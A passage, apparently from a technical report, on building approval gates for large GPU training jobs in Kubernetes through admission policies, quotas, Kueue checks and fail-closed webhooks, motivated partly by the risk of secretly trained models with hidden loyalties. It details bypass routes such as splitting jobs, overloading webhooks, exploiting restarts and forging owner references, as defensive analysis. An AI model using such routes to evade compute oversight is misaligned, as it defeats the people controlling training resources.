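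If the GPU rule omitted the question marks and used `object.metadata.annotations['example.com/gpu-approval']`, the expression would produce an error instead of empty text for a large Job without the annotation. The API server would refuse the Job under `Fail`, the default, though with a confusing message. It would admit the Job under `Ignore`, so the gate would let through the jobs it is meant to stop. An approval policy therefore needs `Fail`, and its binding needs `Deny`, because a binding that only warns turns the error into a warning as well.

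A missing parameter is another possible cause. If `parameterNotFoundAction` is `Allow`, deleting the ConfigMap turns off the gate. `Deny` applies the failure policy, which blocks Jobs only if it is set to `Fail`. The API server then refuses every new or changed Job, including those that use a single GPU, until someone restores the ConfigMap.

Some mistakes produce no error when the rule runs. If the author misspelled `parallelism` when reading it as an optional field, the expression would use the default of 1, and the 512-GPU Job would count as 8 GPUs and pass. When someone creates a policy, the API server rejects invalid syntax but only adds a warning to the policy's status for a field that doesn't exist. In a Kubernetes demonstration of the stable release, a webhook rewritten as a policy contained the field name `Privileged`, mistakenly capitalized. The API server accepted the policy, and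 the warning appeared only when the author read the object back. Operators should therefore check a new policy's status and test the policy with a Job it should refuse.

The API server also limits how much computation a policy can use. Kubernetes' *Admissionregistration* states that each combination of policy, binding and parameter gets its own computation budget, so a colleague's computation-heavy policy can't use up the approval rule's budget. An evaluation that exceeds its budget counts as an error, which gives an operator another reason to choose `Fail`. Under `Ignore`, a researcher could get past a rule by making it exceed its budget, perhaps by submitting a file with a very long list for it to process. This is unlikely with the GPU rule because it is simple.

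### Two gaps in policies stored in the cluster

The API server stores these policies in etcd, the same database that holds Jobs, so a new cluster has no policies until someone creates them. The API server can accept requests in the meantime. The same gap can occur when an operator restores a cluster from a backup or recovers from an etcd failure, and the Kubernetes project warns that it can then be significant. If a researcher submitted the 512-GPU Job during this gap, the rule would not stop it later.

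Policies stored in the cluster also can't prevent their own removal. The API server doesn't apply them, or ordinary webhooks, to requests that change policies, bindings or webhook configurations, because a faulty rule could then block every attempt to repair it. An administrator with enough permissions can therefore delete the approval rule, submit the Job and recreate the rule. The 2022 proposal would have let policies check changes to webhook configurations, but Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* now excludes those changes too.

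Manifest-based admission control addresses both gaps by reading policies from files on the API server's disk. The operator puts the files in a directory and gives the directory's path in a configuration file that the API server reads when it starts. The API server loads the policies before it serves any requests, and keeps enforcing them if etcd becomes unavailable. Nobody can view, change or delete these policies through the API.

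The first version of the GPU rule could go on disk with few changes. The names of the policy and binding must end in `.static.k8s.io`, which Kubernetes reserves for this purpose, and both objects should be in the same file so that the API server loads them together. The version with an approval list can't go on disk, because a policy in a file can't use parameters. Files can also configure webhooks, but they must give each webhook's URL, since the cluster's internal service network may not be available when the API server starts.

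An operator who wants the approval list can keep the policy that uses it in the cluster and protect that policy with another on disk. Kubernetes published an example policy that blocks users from changing or deleting any policy, binding or webhook configuration with a certain label. It checks the label on the stored version of the object, so an administrator can't get around it by removing the label first.

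This protection has to cover everything the gate depends on. An administrator who can't edit the policy could still add a false approval to the ConfigMap. Another policy on disk could allow only a group of approvers to change that ConfigMap, but an administrator who can impersonate other users could still act as one of them. For Gatekeeper, the protection would also have to cover the ConstraintTemplate and the Constraint, which the published example doesn't protect.

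Kubernetes' sample bindings for ordinary security rules exempt `kube-system`, the namespace for the cluster's own components. An operator who copied that exemption into the GPU rule would let anyone with permission to create Jobs in `kube-system` use 512 GPUs there.

### Invalid files and multiple API servers

The API server won't start if a file is invalid. The Kubernetes project considers this safer than running without the expected policies. Once running, the API server watches the directory and loads changes without a restart. If a changed file is invalid, the server logs an error and keeps using the last valid version.

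A failed change can therefore go unnoticed. Suppose an operator lowers the threshold from 64 to 32 but makes a typo elsewhere in the file. The API server continues to enforce 64, and jobs of 40 GPUs keep passing without approval. If nobody corrects the file, the API server will fail to start at its next restart, perhaps weeks later. The operator can set an alert on the API server's published count of failed reloads.

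Large clusters often run several API servers, each of which reads only its own files. Kubernetes doesn't synchronise these files, so operators have to distribute them with their own tools. If only two of three API servers have the rule that blocks unapproved GPU Jobs, and requests go to the servers at random, an unapproved Job has a one-in-three chance of passing at each attempt, and a researcher can keep resubmitting it. To help operators detect differences, each API server publishes a hash, a short code computed from the contents of its files.

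The hidden policies also make refusals harder to investigate. *KEP-5793*, the Kubernetes design document for the feature, lists as drawbacks that users can't see all the active rules through the API and that it may be hard to tell which kind of rule caused a refusal without access to metrics or logs.

### Whether operators can use it yet

Kubernetes announced manifest-based admission control in May 2026 as an alpha feature of version 1.36, off by default. It moved to beta in version 1.37, released on 26 August (Kubernetes, 2026), and is on by default from that version, according to the Kubernetes feature list. A cluster without policy files behaves as before. Version 1.37 was still the current release on 23 November, when Kubernetes published a preview of 1.38 (Kubernetes, 2026).

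The feature is therefore available but not yet stable. Before declaring it stable, the Kubernetes project wants feedback from at least two production users and evidence of stable production use over at least two releases. An organisation that adopts it now should test each upgrade with particular care, because an API server that can't read its policy configuration won't start.

An organisation that runs its own control plane can use the feature today. In a managed cloud cluster, the provider controls the API server's start-up settings and disk, so customers can use the feature only if the provider lets them supply the files. Kubernetes has no standard way to supply them through the API, which by design can't change these policies. Customers of a managed service should assume they don't have this protection unless their provider documents it.

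### What it changes for the three submitters

Storing the policy on disk makes little difference to the researcher who forgot to ask for approval. She gets the same error as before, except that the rule now also applies if she submits the Job just after the cluster starts.

The researcher who deliberately avoids asking for approval usually has no permission to change policies, so protecting them doesn't hinder him much either. He can no longer exploit a restart, but he can still split his work into Jobs of 64 GPUs. If the organisation relies only on the version of the rule that can be stored on disk, he can also make up a request number.

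This affects administrators the most. An administrator who can act only through the API can no longer remove the rule, because editing or deleting the file that defines it requires control of the API server's disk. An organisation can therefore require two people for a change to the gate by giving cluster administration and access to the control-plane machines to different teams. A senior executive who wanted the gate changed would then have to persuade or order someone in each team.

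The separation fails if an administrator can reach the disk through the API. In many self-managed clusters, someone with full permissions can start a Pod on a control-plane machine and give it access to the machine's files, including the policy directory. The operator needs another policy on disk to forbid such Pods. The Kubernetes documentation mentions ConfigMaps as a way to distribute the policy files. An approval gate shouldn't use this method if the ConfigMap is in the same cluster, because an administrator who can edit the ConfigMap could change the rule through the API.

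## The case for capping GPUs with quotas and queues

A gate can also limit how many GPUs a team uses at once, without evaluating each job. Teams start with no GPUs and need approval to get some. A team granted 64 GPUs can run whatever fits within that number, but a 512-GPU run needs a larger grant. Splitting the run into smaller Jobs doesn't avoid the limit, because it applies to their total.

Kubernetes has a built-in feature for capping GPU use, the resource quota. Kueue, an add-on from the Kubernetes project, applies similar limits to whole jobs and can make them wait for someone's decision.

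### What a quota counts

A ResourceQuota is an object that limits what the Pods in one namespace may request in total. A plugin inside the API server enforces it during admission, so it needs no separate service. This quota gives the `research` namespace 64 GPUs:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: gpu-cap
  namespace: research
spec:
  hard:
    requests.nvidia.com/gpu: 64
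```

A GPU quota must use the `requests.` prefix, according to Kubernetes' *Policies*, because a container's GPU request always equals its limit. A quota can cap CPU requests and CPU limits separately because a container can request less CPU than its limit. The example Job's file contains only a GPU limit, but Kubernetes treats that as the request too, so the quota counts it.

A quota that uses the wrong resource name can look normal but limit nothing. D2iQ's *GPU Resource Quotas Not Reporting Values*, a support article from a Kubernetes vendor, describes quotas that showed zero GPUs in use even though running tasks exceeded the intended limit, and cites the prefix rule as the explanation. An operator can check by starting a GPU Pod and seeing whether the quota's reported usage rises. GPUs that Pods request through Dynamic Resource Allocation, a newer method, may need a separate quota entry.

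When someone asks to create a Pod, the plugin adds its GPUs to those of all unfinished Pods in the namespace. If the total would exceed 64, the API server refuses the Pod with error 403. The message follows a fixed format, which SUSE, a Linux company, shows in its guide to GPU limits. For an 8-GPU Pod in a full `research` namespace, the main part would read:

```text
exceeded quota: gpu-cap, requested: requests.nvidia.com/gpu=8,
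used: requests.nvidia.com/gpu=64, limited: requests.nvidia.com/gpu=64
```

Unlike a CEL rule, a quota has no field for instructions on requesting approval. Its rejection message does include the quota's name, so an operator could choose a name that points people to the right place.

### Why Kubernetes accepts the Job but refuses its Pods

The quota applies to Pods, and a Job contains only a template for them. The API server therefore accepts the 512-GPU Job, and the researcher sees a success message in the terminal. When the Job controller then tries to create the Pods, the first eight use eight GPUs each, or 64 in total, and the API server rejects the other 56 Pods. The Kubernetes documentation describes the same behaviour for Deployments, which keep a set number of Pods running, and advises users to check the object's status to see what happened.

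If a team's quota admits only eight of the Pods in a 512-GPU training Job, the run can't go ahead, but those eight Pods hold the team's whole allowance while the training program waits for the rest. Until someone deletes the Job, the rest of the team can't start even a single-GPU experiment. A per-job rule avoids this by refusing the Job itself, so an operator who relies on quotas has a good reason to keep a per-job rule too.

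### Eight Jobs of 64 GPUs

The researcher who is trying to avoid approval can get past a per-job rule by splitting the 512-GPU run into eight Jobs, each with 8 Pods and 64 GPUs. Lowering the per-job limit only makes him submit more Jobs. NVIDIA's *Policy YAML Examples*, for instance, shows a maximum of two GPUs per workspace, but that would not stop anyone from opening several.

Under a quota of 64 GPUs, his first Job uses the whole allowance. The first Pod of the second Job would bring the total to 72, so the API server rejects it, and it rejects the Pods of the other six Jobs for the same reason. The same would happen if he created the Pods directly or through another kind of object.

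Submitting several Jobs at the same moment doesn't help a user get around a quota, though it might get them past a policy engine that adds up existing Jobs. A quota keeps a running total, which rises as soon as a request arrives, according to Red Hat, whose OpenShift platform is based on Kubernetes.

A GPU quota covers only one namespace, so a user who can create Jobs in eight namespaces, each with a quota of 64 GPUs, can still use 512. An operator who wants to limit a person or a team has to add up the quotas of every namespace that person or team can use.

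A quota doesn't limit how long a team uses its GPUs. Finished Pods no longer count toward it, so when one Job ends, the Job controller can create Pods for the next. Running 64 GPUs for eight weeks gives 86,016 GPU-hours, as much as 512 GPUs for one week. If the training program can run on fewer GPUs, the quota delays the run without reducing the amount of computation it can eventually use. The delay is still useful because colleagues have eight weeks to notice the run instead of one.

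### Making zero the default

If someone creates a namespace and forgets to add a quota, the number of GPUs that users can request there has no cap. A US defence department security guide for OpenShift, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), treats any user namespace without a ResourceQuota as a failed check. The check only requires that a quota exists, so a namespace that limits Pods and CPU would pass even if its users could request any number of GPUs. The check also skips the `default` namespace and any namespace whose name starts with `kube-` or `openshift`.

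The quota plugin has a setting, `limitedResources`, that reverses the default. Red Hat suggests it for expensive computing and storage, so that a team can use none until an administrator grants it a quota. The setting belongs in an `AdmissionConfiguration` file, in the part for the `ResourceQuota` plugin. The entry for GPUs would be:

```yaml
limitedResources:
- resource: pods
  matchContains:
  - requests.nvidia.com/gpu
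```

The plugin checks which resources each new Pod would use. If a resource's name contains the text under `matchContains`, the API server refuses the Pod unless its namespace has a quota that covers that resource. A Pod that requests no GPUs is unaffected.

The Kubernetes 1.36 documentation still uses the setting to restrict high-priority Pods and certain placement rules, and Kubernetes' *package resourcequota*, which defines the plugin's settings, describes `matchContains` with a storage example. The GPU version follows the same pattern. A tester applied the pattern to CPU in Red Hat's *Bug 1450366*, which reports that an old version of OpenShift still created limited resources when no quota covered them. An operator should therefore submit a GPU Pod to a namespace without a quota and confirm that the API server refuses it.

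The API server reads this configuration from a file whose path the operator sets with a start-up flag. An administrator with only API access can't change the file, so the configuration has the same protection as a policy stored on disk. It also has the same drawback, because customers of a managed cloud cluster usually can't set the flag.

Those customers can set a quota of zero GPUs in every namespace and raise it on approval. To cover new namespaces, they could add an in-process policy that refuses GPU Pods unless the namespace has a certain label. Only administrators could add the label, and they would do so after creating the quota.

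### How Kueue holds a job

A quota can let only part of a training job start because it evaluates Pods one at a time. Kubernetes' *Introducing Kueue* (2022) describes Kueue as a queueing controller that manages a batch job as a single unit and leaves the handling of individual Pods to existing components.

An object called a ClusterQueue sets the limits for a pool of resources that several namespaces can share. Each namespace has a LocalQueue that points to a ClusterQueue. If the LocalQueues in the research team's eight namespaces all point to one ClusterQueue with 64 GPUs, the whole team shares that limit. A ResourceQuota can't set a shared limit across namespaces.

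To use the queue, the researcher adds a label with its name to her Job:

```yaml
metadata:
  labels:
    kueue.x-k8s.io/queue-name: research-queue
```

Kueue keeps the Job suspended by holding its `suspend` field at true. While the field is true, the Job controller creates no Pods, so the stored Job uses no GPUs. Kueue creates its own record of the Job, called a Workload, which lists the 64 Pods and their GPUs. When the ClusterQueue has 512 GPUs free, Kueue reserves all of them for this Workload. It then runs any further checks the operator has configured. If they pass, Kueue sets `suspend` to false and the Job controller creates the Pods.

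Kueue's term for this decision is admission, but it happens after the API server's own admission stage. The 64 Pods still go through that stage when the controller creates them, so a namespace ResourceQuota of 64 would reject most of them.

If the ClusterQueue had a limit of 64 GPUs, the 512-GPU Job would wait until someone raised it. The limit would therefore work as a simple approval gate, as long as the queue couldn't exceed it. According to Kueue's *Concepts*, ClusterQueues can form a cohort, a group whose members can borrow each other's unused quota. If other teams in the cohort left 448 GPUs idle, the research team could borrow them and start the 512-GPU Job without approval. To prevent this, the operator should keep the queue out of cohorts or cap its borrowing.

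### Waiting for an approval

Kueue's further checks, called admission checks, can depend on a program outside Kueue, and one of the built-in checks does. In Kueue's example, a job needs 16 GPUs that the cluster doesn't yet have. Another program requests four machines with 4 GPUs each from the cloud provider, and Kueue starts the job once they are ready.

An approval could take the place of the machines. Kueue lets operators create their own checks, and this configuration adds one to the research team's queue:

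```yaml
apiVersion: kueue.x-k8s.io/v1beta2
kind: AdmissionCheck
metadata:
  name: gpu-approval
spec:
  controllerName: example.com/gpu-approval
---
apiVersion: kueue.x-k8s.io/v1beta2
kind: ClusterQueue
metadata:
  name: research
spec:
  namespaceSelector: {}
  resourceGroups:
  - coveredResources: ["nvidia.com/gpu"]
    flavors:
    - name: default-flavor
      resources:
      - name: nvidia.com/gpu
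        nominalQuota: 512
  admissionChecksStrategy:
    admissionChecks:
    - name: gpu-approval
```

A flavor is a class of hardware, such as one model of GPU. A real queue would usually cover CPU and memory as well.

The organisation has to write the program behind `example.com/gpu-approval`. For each Workload, the program would add up the GPUs and mark the check `Ready` at once if the total is 64 or less. For a larger Workload it would leave the check `Pending`, send the details to the approvers and wait. Kueue's *Admission Check* also defines the states `Retry`, which sends the Workload back to the queue, and `Rejected`, which deactivates it until somebody reactivates it.

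Marking a check `Rejected` also works on a running job. Kueue evicts the Workload, which stops the job and releases its GPUs. Approvers could use this to withdraw an approval, whereas an admission rule has no effect once a job has started. When an operator adds a check to a queue with running jobs, Kueue lets the jobs continue but gives each a `Pending` entry for the new check. The approval program could then review these jobs and reject any that nobody had approved.

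According to Kueue's *Admission*, Kueue reserves quota before it runs the checks, and no other job can use the reserved quota. If the approvers took three days to decide on the 512-GPU Job, the team's entire quota would be idle for three days. The program could avoid this by returning `Retry` with a delay of an hour, for example. Kueue would release the quota and requeue the job after the delay.

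Another option is to hold the Job before Kueue reserves anything. Kueue's *Labels and Annotations* describes the `kueue.x-k8s.io/admission-gated-by` annotation, which lists one or more gates. The Job can't enter the reservation step until all the gates are removed. Users can add gates only when they create the Job, but can remove them later. The feature is in beta and on by default.

An in-process policy could make this annotation compulsory. It would reject any new Job above 64 GPUs that lacks a gate called `example.com/gpu-approval`, prevent smaller Jobs from growing past 64 later, and allow only members of an approvers' group to remove the gate. Without the last condition, a researcher who can edit her own Job could remove the gate herself. This design needs no custom program, only an approver who edits the Job.

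The admission-check version has one known gap. Kueue can currently admit a Workload without waiting for a queue-wide check if the Workload has no assigned flavor. The example Job still has to wait, because it requests GPUs that the queue covers and therefore receives a flavor.

### Jobs that skip the queue

By default, Kueue manages only jobs with a queue label. A Job without the label starts immediately, as if Kueue weren't installed. Verda, a GPU cloud company, tells its customers this and adds that the quota in its ready-made queue is effectively unlimited. Those settings are reasonable for a company that wants Kueue to be optional, but an operator who wants it to act as a gate would need to change them.

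Kueue's documentation lists several ways to make queueing compulsory. The mildest is a default queue, whose label Kueue adds to any job without a queue label. If a researcher forgets the label, the job is still queued automatically.

A stricter method is to set `manageJobsWithoutQueueName` to true. Kueue then suspends every job without a queue label until somebody adds one. Kueue's *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName* lists two namespaces that are exempt by default, `kube-system` and Kueue's own. *Opt-in Namespace Management* explains that Kueue checks the namespace first, so it ignores a Job in an exempt namespace even if the Job has a queue label. If the operator instead selects namespaces by a label, anyone who can remove that label from a namespace can take the namespace out of Kueue's control.

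The operator can also refuse unlabelled jobs. Kueue's *Setup a Job Admission Policy* provides an in-process policy that rejects any Job without a queue label in the chosen namespaces. It exempts Jobs that belong to a JobSet, an object that manages several Jobs together, because Kueue has already admitted the JobSet. The policy recognises these Jobs by an owner reference in the submitted object. Users can write that reference themselves, so a researcher avoiding approval might try to pass off an unlabelled Job as part of a small JobSet. An approval gate would also need to check that the JobSet controller's account created any Job it exempts.

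All these methods depend on Kueue supporting the kind of object the user submits. The operator has to turn on support for plain Pods and Deployments, for example. Kueue can also have bugs in how it handles the objects it supports. According to its release notes, version 0.20 fixed a bug that let users enlarge one type of workload after admission and run more Pods than its reserved quota covered.

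A ResourceQuota can limit the damage in these cases because it counts Pods regardless of what created them. But it must be at least as large as the biggest job that Kueue may start in the namespace. With a permanent ResourceQuota of 512, a researcher who found a way around Kueue could use all 512 GPUs whenever they were free. An operator can instead keep the quota at 64 and raise it only when an approved job is about to start.

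### Holding a job or refusing it

Holding a job is more convenient than rejecting it for users who intend to ask for approval. They submit the job once, and it starts when the approvers agree and the GPUs are free, even overnight. The waiting Job can serve as the request, so users don't have to describe it again in a form, and approvers can look at the actual manifest. If the API server rejects the Job, users have to get approval and then submit it again.

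Refusing a Job is a better way to inform a user who forgot to get approval than holding it. Within seconds, she sees an error that explains what to do. If the Job is held, the terminal shows that Kubernetes created it, and she may assume it's waiting for free GPUs. Unless the approval program notifies her or the approvers, the Job could wait for days without anyone knowing that it needs a decision.

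A held Job also gives people more opportunities to start it improperly than a refused Job, which leaves nothing in the cluster to edit or release. The held Job stays there with its `suspend` field set to true. Together AI, another GPU cloud company, tells users to set that field in their own files for Kueue to change later. A researcher who can edit the Job could try changing the field himself, so the gate needs a rule that lets only Kueue change it. After the approvers have read the file but before the Job starts, he could also alter the program it runs.

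An organisation can use both admission policies and queues. The API server would refuse large Jobs that lack a queue label or an approval gate and return an error explaining the requirement. Kueue would hold those that have them. Most users would see an error only the first time.

### Purpose, reuse and control of the limits

The main objection to managing capacity is that a quota limits how many GPUs a team uses but not what it uses them for. A team with a permanent grant of 512 GPUs could train a model with a secret loyalty as easily as the model it described to the approvers. A per-job rule isn't much better at detecting this by itself, because a Job's file identifies a program and its hardware, not what the model will learn. However, it does make someone look at each large run. Davidson and colleagues proposed extra sign-off for projects that use a lot of computing power. A grant for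 one project fits that proposal quite well, but a permanent grant to a team that runs many projects does not. Small permanent grants, with a separate decision for anything larger, keep most of the convenience while still having a person review the large runs.

A quota increase can also outlast the run it was approved for. If an approver raises the research quota to 512 for a two-week run and nobody lowers it, the team can start a different 512-GPU run in week three. Lowering the quota to 64 as soon as the approved Pods have started would prevent this, but it could stall the approved run. Kubernetes doesn't apply quota changes to existing Pods, but if a machine fails in the second week, the Job controller has to replace a Pod. The other 63 Pods already use 504 GPUs, far above the new limit, so the API server refuses the replacement.

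A separate namespace for each approved run avoids this. The namespace has a quota of 512 GPUs, only the approved project can create Jobs in it, and the operator deletes it when the run ends. The project could still stop the approved Job early and use the remaining time for another. Kueue's admission checks are stricter because they apply to each Workload, so the second job would need its own approval. Kueue also has a label that limits how long a job may run, and an in-process policy could require it on large Jobs. For a two-week approval, the label would be set to 1,209,600 seconds.

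Anyone who can edit a quota can in effect approve GPU use, whether or not the organisation intended it. A team leader with permission to edit quotas in the `research` namespace could raise the limit from 64 GPUs to 512 without asking anyone. The Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to restrict who can update or delete a quota, and suggests doing so with an in-process policy. Where `limitedResources` is on for GPUs, the policy also has to cover creation, because a namespace without a quota gets no GPUs and anyone who can create its first quota can grant it any number.

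Kueue has more objects to protect. Anyone who can edit the ClusterQueue can raise its limit or remove the approval check. Kueue also stores the result of each check in the Workload's status, so anyone who can write to that status can mark the check `Ready`. An operator can reserve these permissions for the approvers and the programs that need them, and store the policies that enforce this on the API server's disk. The team leader would then have to apply for the 512 GPUs.

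## Whether the check should fail open or fail closed

Suppose a researcher submits the 512-GPU Job without approval while the policy engine is down. The API server gets no usable answer from the engine, so it follows the webhook's failure policy. Under `Ignore`, the check fails open and the Job starts. Under `Fail`, the check fails closed and the API server refuses the Job, but it also refuses approved Jobs until someone repairs the engine.

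Failing closed is usually the better choice for an approval gate, provided the webhook covers little besides GPU jobs. Fail-closed webhooks that covered much more have halted whole clusters.

### What counts as a failure

Kubernetes applies the failure policy when the API server can't complete its call to the webhook. This can happen for several reasons:

- The engine doesn't reply before the timeout, which is 10 seconds by default.
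- The API server can't connect to the engine, for example because none of the engine's Pods are running.
- The engine's certificate isn't valid for the service's name, so the API server can't set up an encrypted connection.
- The reply is invalid, for example because it leaves out the request's `uid`.
- After an upgrade, the API server and the engine no longer support a common version of the AdmissionReview message.

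If the policy engine replies `allowed: false`, the API server rejects the request under either failure policy, because that reply does not count as a failure. A faulty engine that refuses every request will therefore block Jobs even if the operator has chosen `Ignore`.

Kubernetes recommends a short timeout, because each call delays the request and a webhook should normally answer within milliseconds. Gatekeeper's published configuration uses three seconds. A short timeout causes trouble if the rule has to query the organisation's approval system. Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* lists calls to outside services as one reason Open Policy Agent may answer too late, and suggests loading the data into the agent beforehand. With a three-second timeout and `Ignore`, Kubernetes would skip the approval check if the approval system took four seconds to respond.

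Errors can also occur in the match conditions, which the API server evaluates to decide whether to call the engine. If any condition is false, the API server skips the webhook, even if another condition produced an error. If none is false but at least one produced an error, the API server applies the failure policy without calling the webhook.

Suppose an operator wants to check only Jobs that request GPUs, and tests each container with `c.resources.limits['nvidia.com/gpu'] != '0'`. A Job without GPUs has no such limit, so the expression produces an error. Under `Fail`, the API server would refuse ordinary CPU jobs even though the engine was working normally.

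### Different defaults

Kubernetes sets a webhook's failure policy to `Fail` by default. Kyverno does the same, according to *Policy Settings* in its version 1.11 documentation. Under `Ignore`, Kyverno also disregards failed calls to image registries, so a policy that depends on the contents of a container image could pass a Job without examining the image.

Gatekeeper's default failure policy is `Ignore`. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, written for version 3.17, explains that the project relies on its audit scan to find invalid objects admitted while the webhook was down. If an organisation adds the GPU rule to a default installation, its cluster will admit jobs without checking them against the rule whenever Gatekeeper stops responding. Operators should check the value in their own cluster, since an installation package can override a project's default.

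### The case for failing open

A broken check should not stop a whole cluster. Gatekeeper's standard webhook receives almost every request to create or change an object, so under `Fail` the cluster could be no more reliable than Gatekeeper. Styra, Gatekeeper's original developer, advises against failing closed for any webhook that covers all object types. It suggests letting requests through and finding violations afterwards.

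Styra tells operators to remove or correct every existing violation until the count is zero, then set an alert for any increase. A violation that appears during an outage then stands out. Rules that only report violations can't be included, because the objects they admit would keep the count above zero.

The approach suits training runs better than many other things a policy might check, because little of a run's work happens in its first hour. If someone saw the alert and deleted the unapproved Job within an hour, the Job would have used at most 512 GPU-hours, compared with 172,032 for a two-week run on the same GPUs.

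However, someone has to be available at all hours to respond to the scan's alerts. The scan also has to keep working when the webhook fails, and a fault in the engine might stop both. A scan can't tell who submitted a Job, so it can't enforce a rule against people approving their own requests.

### The case for failing closed

If a check fails open, anyone who can disrupt the service running it can bypass the check. Kubernetes' *Securing Admission Controllers* (2022), which draws on a threat model by the project's security group, gives this as the reason to fail closed, but acknowledges that failing closed can disrupt the cluster. As a compromise, it suggests that critical checks fail closed and less important ones fail open. Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes security fundamentals* (2024) describes the same attack, in which someone overloads the webhook and then creates objects it would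 have rejected.

A researcher trying to avoid approval may not need special access to get past a check that fails open. If he can create Jobs, he can send so many that the policy engine falls behind and misses its deadline. He could also wait for an outage by running a program that resubmits the Job every few minutes until it gets through.

Automatic retries could have the same effect without anyone intending an attack. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyses a 504-GPU training cluster in South Korea, reports that software there retried failed training sessions automatically, typically after 11 minutes. If similar software kept resubmitting a Job that the gate had refused, it would make about four attempts during a 43-minute outage. Under `Ignore`, the first of those attempts would start the run.

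### Outages that webhooks caused or prolonged

*Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (Barletta, Cinque and colleagues, 2024) classifies 81 publicly reported Kubernetes failures. It distinguishes a stall, in which running programs continue but the cluster can't react to changes, from an outage, in which most programs become unavailable. A webhook that fails closed is likely to cause a stall, because it blocks new requests but doesn't affect running containers. In some clusters, the stall has turned into an outage.

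For example, Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes a 2019 incident at Jetstack, a company that helps customers run Kubernetes. During an upgrade of a development cluster on Google's managed service, a new API server had to update a ConfigMap in `kube-system` before it could pass its health check. Jetstack's webhook covered that ConfigMap, but Open Policy Agent wasn't responding, so the update timed out and the API server kept restarting. Machines could then no longer report that they were healthy, so Google's automatic repair kept destroying and recreating them, which took down every team's programs.

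Egan doesn't give a total duration, but the upgrade overran its 20-minute limit before anyone noticed a problem. The team recovered by deleting the webhook configuration during one of the periods when the API server responded. The team then limited the webhook to the developers' namespaces and the two object types its policy checked, and added a probe that restarts Open Policy Agent when it stops responding.

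*How to Not Destroy Your Kubernetes Clusters*, Ding's talk at the SREcon conference in 2022, describes an outage at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, in a cluster of about 2,000 machines and 30,000 Pods. A test engineer created and deleted a load balancer whose name was too long, and a bug then made the load balancer controller delete every Service in the cluster. A Service gives a program a stable network address, so the webhooks lost theirs. At 18:10, an alert reported widespread failures in creating Pods. Staff traced them to a missing webhook Service at 19:16 and had restored the critical webhook Services by 19:20, 70 minutes after the alert. Restoring the other programs' Services took until 22:25. Extra copies of the webhooks would not have helped, because the API server had no address for reaching any of them.

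Noble (2023), in *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*, describes three more cases, without durations:

- Two copies of Kyverno were on different machines but in the same failure domain, a part of the infrastructure that can fail all at once. When it did, Kubernetes tried to create new Kyverno Pods, and Kyverno's own webhook blocked them.
- During an upgrade that replaced a quarter of the machines at a time, failed webhook calls kept Pods from starting on the new machines. The cloud provider regarded those machines as healthy and went on replacing the others, which would have taken down the whole cluster if nobody had noticed.
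- A test cluster shut down all its worker machines every night. After a colleague installed an application with a webhook that failed closed, the cluster didn't start again the next morning.

In February 2026, a webhook kept an API server from starting during the upgrade of a staging cluster from Kubernetes 1.32 to 1.34, as zwindler recounts in *Kyverno killed my API Server. Again*. Recent versions store the cluster's range of internal addresses in an object that the API server creates on its first start. Kyverno's webhook covered that object, so the API server couldn't create it until Kyverno responded. Kyverno needed the internal network, which couldn't start until the object existed. The administrators couldn't delete the webhook configuration, because that requires a working API server. Instead, they changed the API server's start-up settings to turn off all validating webhooks, and restored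 the settings once the network and Kyverno were running. They later added match conditions to exclude the network objects from the webhook.

zwindler blames the `Fail` setting, but the log in the post records a refusal by Kyverno's webhook, with a failed connection to the cluster's API as the reason. If Kyverno did send that refusal, `Ignore` would not have prevented the incident.

The incident most similar to a training cluster's problem lasted five days at an unnamed streaming company. *We all fall down* retells an engineer friend's account of it. A large video-encoding job had filled the cluster, and the security team had given one of its own programs a very high priority, so Kubernetes evicted the only copy of Kyverno to make room for that program. Without Kyverno, the API server admitted no new Pods, including a replacement for Kyverno. Another team with more permissions eventually deleted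 the admission rules. Once Kyverno was running again, the company restored the rules, added more copies of Kyverno and gave it a higher priority.

In the Jetstack, staging-cluster and streaming incidents, recovery meant turning off the check. An organisation that chooses `Fail` therefore has to scan for unapproved jobs after an outage, because someone could have submitted one while the check was off.

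None of these accounts shows how often webhooks fail. Barletta and colleagues explain that failure rates can't be estimated from public reports, because companies tend to describe their worst failures and nobody systematically collects the rest. Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for admission webhooks.

### Comparing the costs

If the check works 99.9% of the time (an assumption, since no measured rate is available), it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Under `Ignore`, a single unapproved job submitted during that time can run for weeks.

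The harm from `Fail` depends on whether the check covers Jobs or Pods. A check on Jobs affects people who submit or change one during the outage. Lablup counted 224 training sessions that used more than one machine over 73 days, or about 92 a month. If each had been a new Job and people had submitted them at random times, the broken check would have refused roughly one a year, which the researcher would have had to resubmit later. Runs already in progress would have continued, and the Job controller could still have replaced their failed Pods, because its requests for Pods don't go through a check that covers only Jobs.

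A fail-closed check that also covers Pods can interrupt a run in progress. When a machine fails, the run needs a replacement Pod, and the API server refuses it while the check is down. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, describes two kinds of recovery on Kubernetes, replacing only the faulty Pods or rescheduling the whole job, and both need new Pods.

Meta's experience gives an idea of how often this would happen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. If each interruption needs new Pods, and outages of the check are independent of interruptions, the expected number of collisions in a month is

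419 ÷ 54 × 30 × 0.001 = 0.23,

or one about every four months. More recent figures come from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. They report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, and a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. The same calculation for different sizes gives:

| Training run | Interruptions in 30 days | Collisions per month | One collision every |
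|---|---|---|---|
| 64 servers with 8 GPUs each, at the rate in Salpekar and colleagues | 4.4 | 0.004 | 19 years |
| 504 GPUs, Lablup (17 failures in 55 days) | 9.3 | 0.009 | 9 years |
| Up to 16,384 GPUs, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 233 | 0.23 | 4 months |
| 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues | 2,400 | 2.4 | 12 days |

For the 512-GPU example, failing closed wastes very little GPU time. If the 43 minutes came as a single outage, a collision would delay the run by about 22 minutes on average and leave the GPUs idle for a total of 184 GPU-hours. Such a collision would happen once in a decade or two. An unapproved two-week run would use more than 900 times as many GPU-hours.

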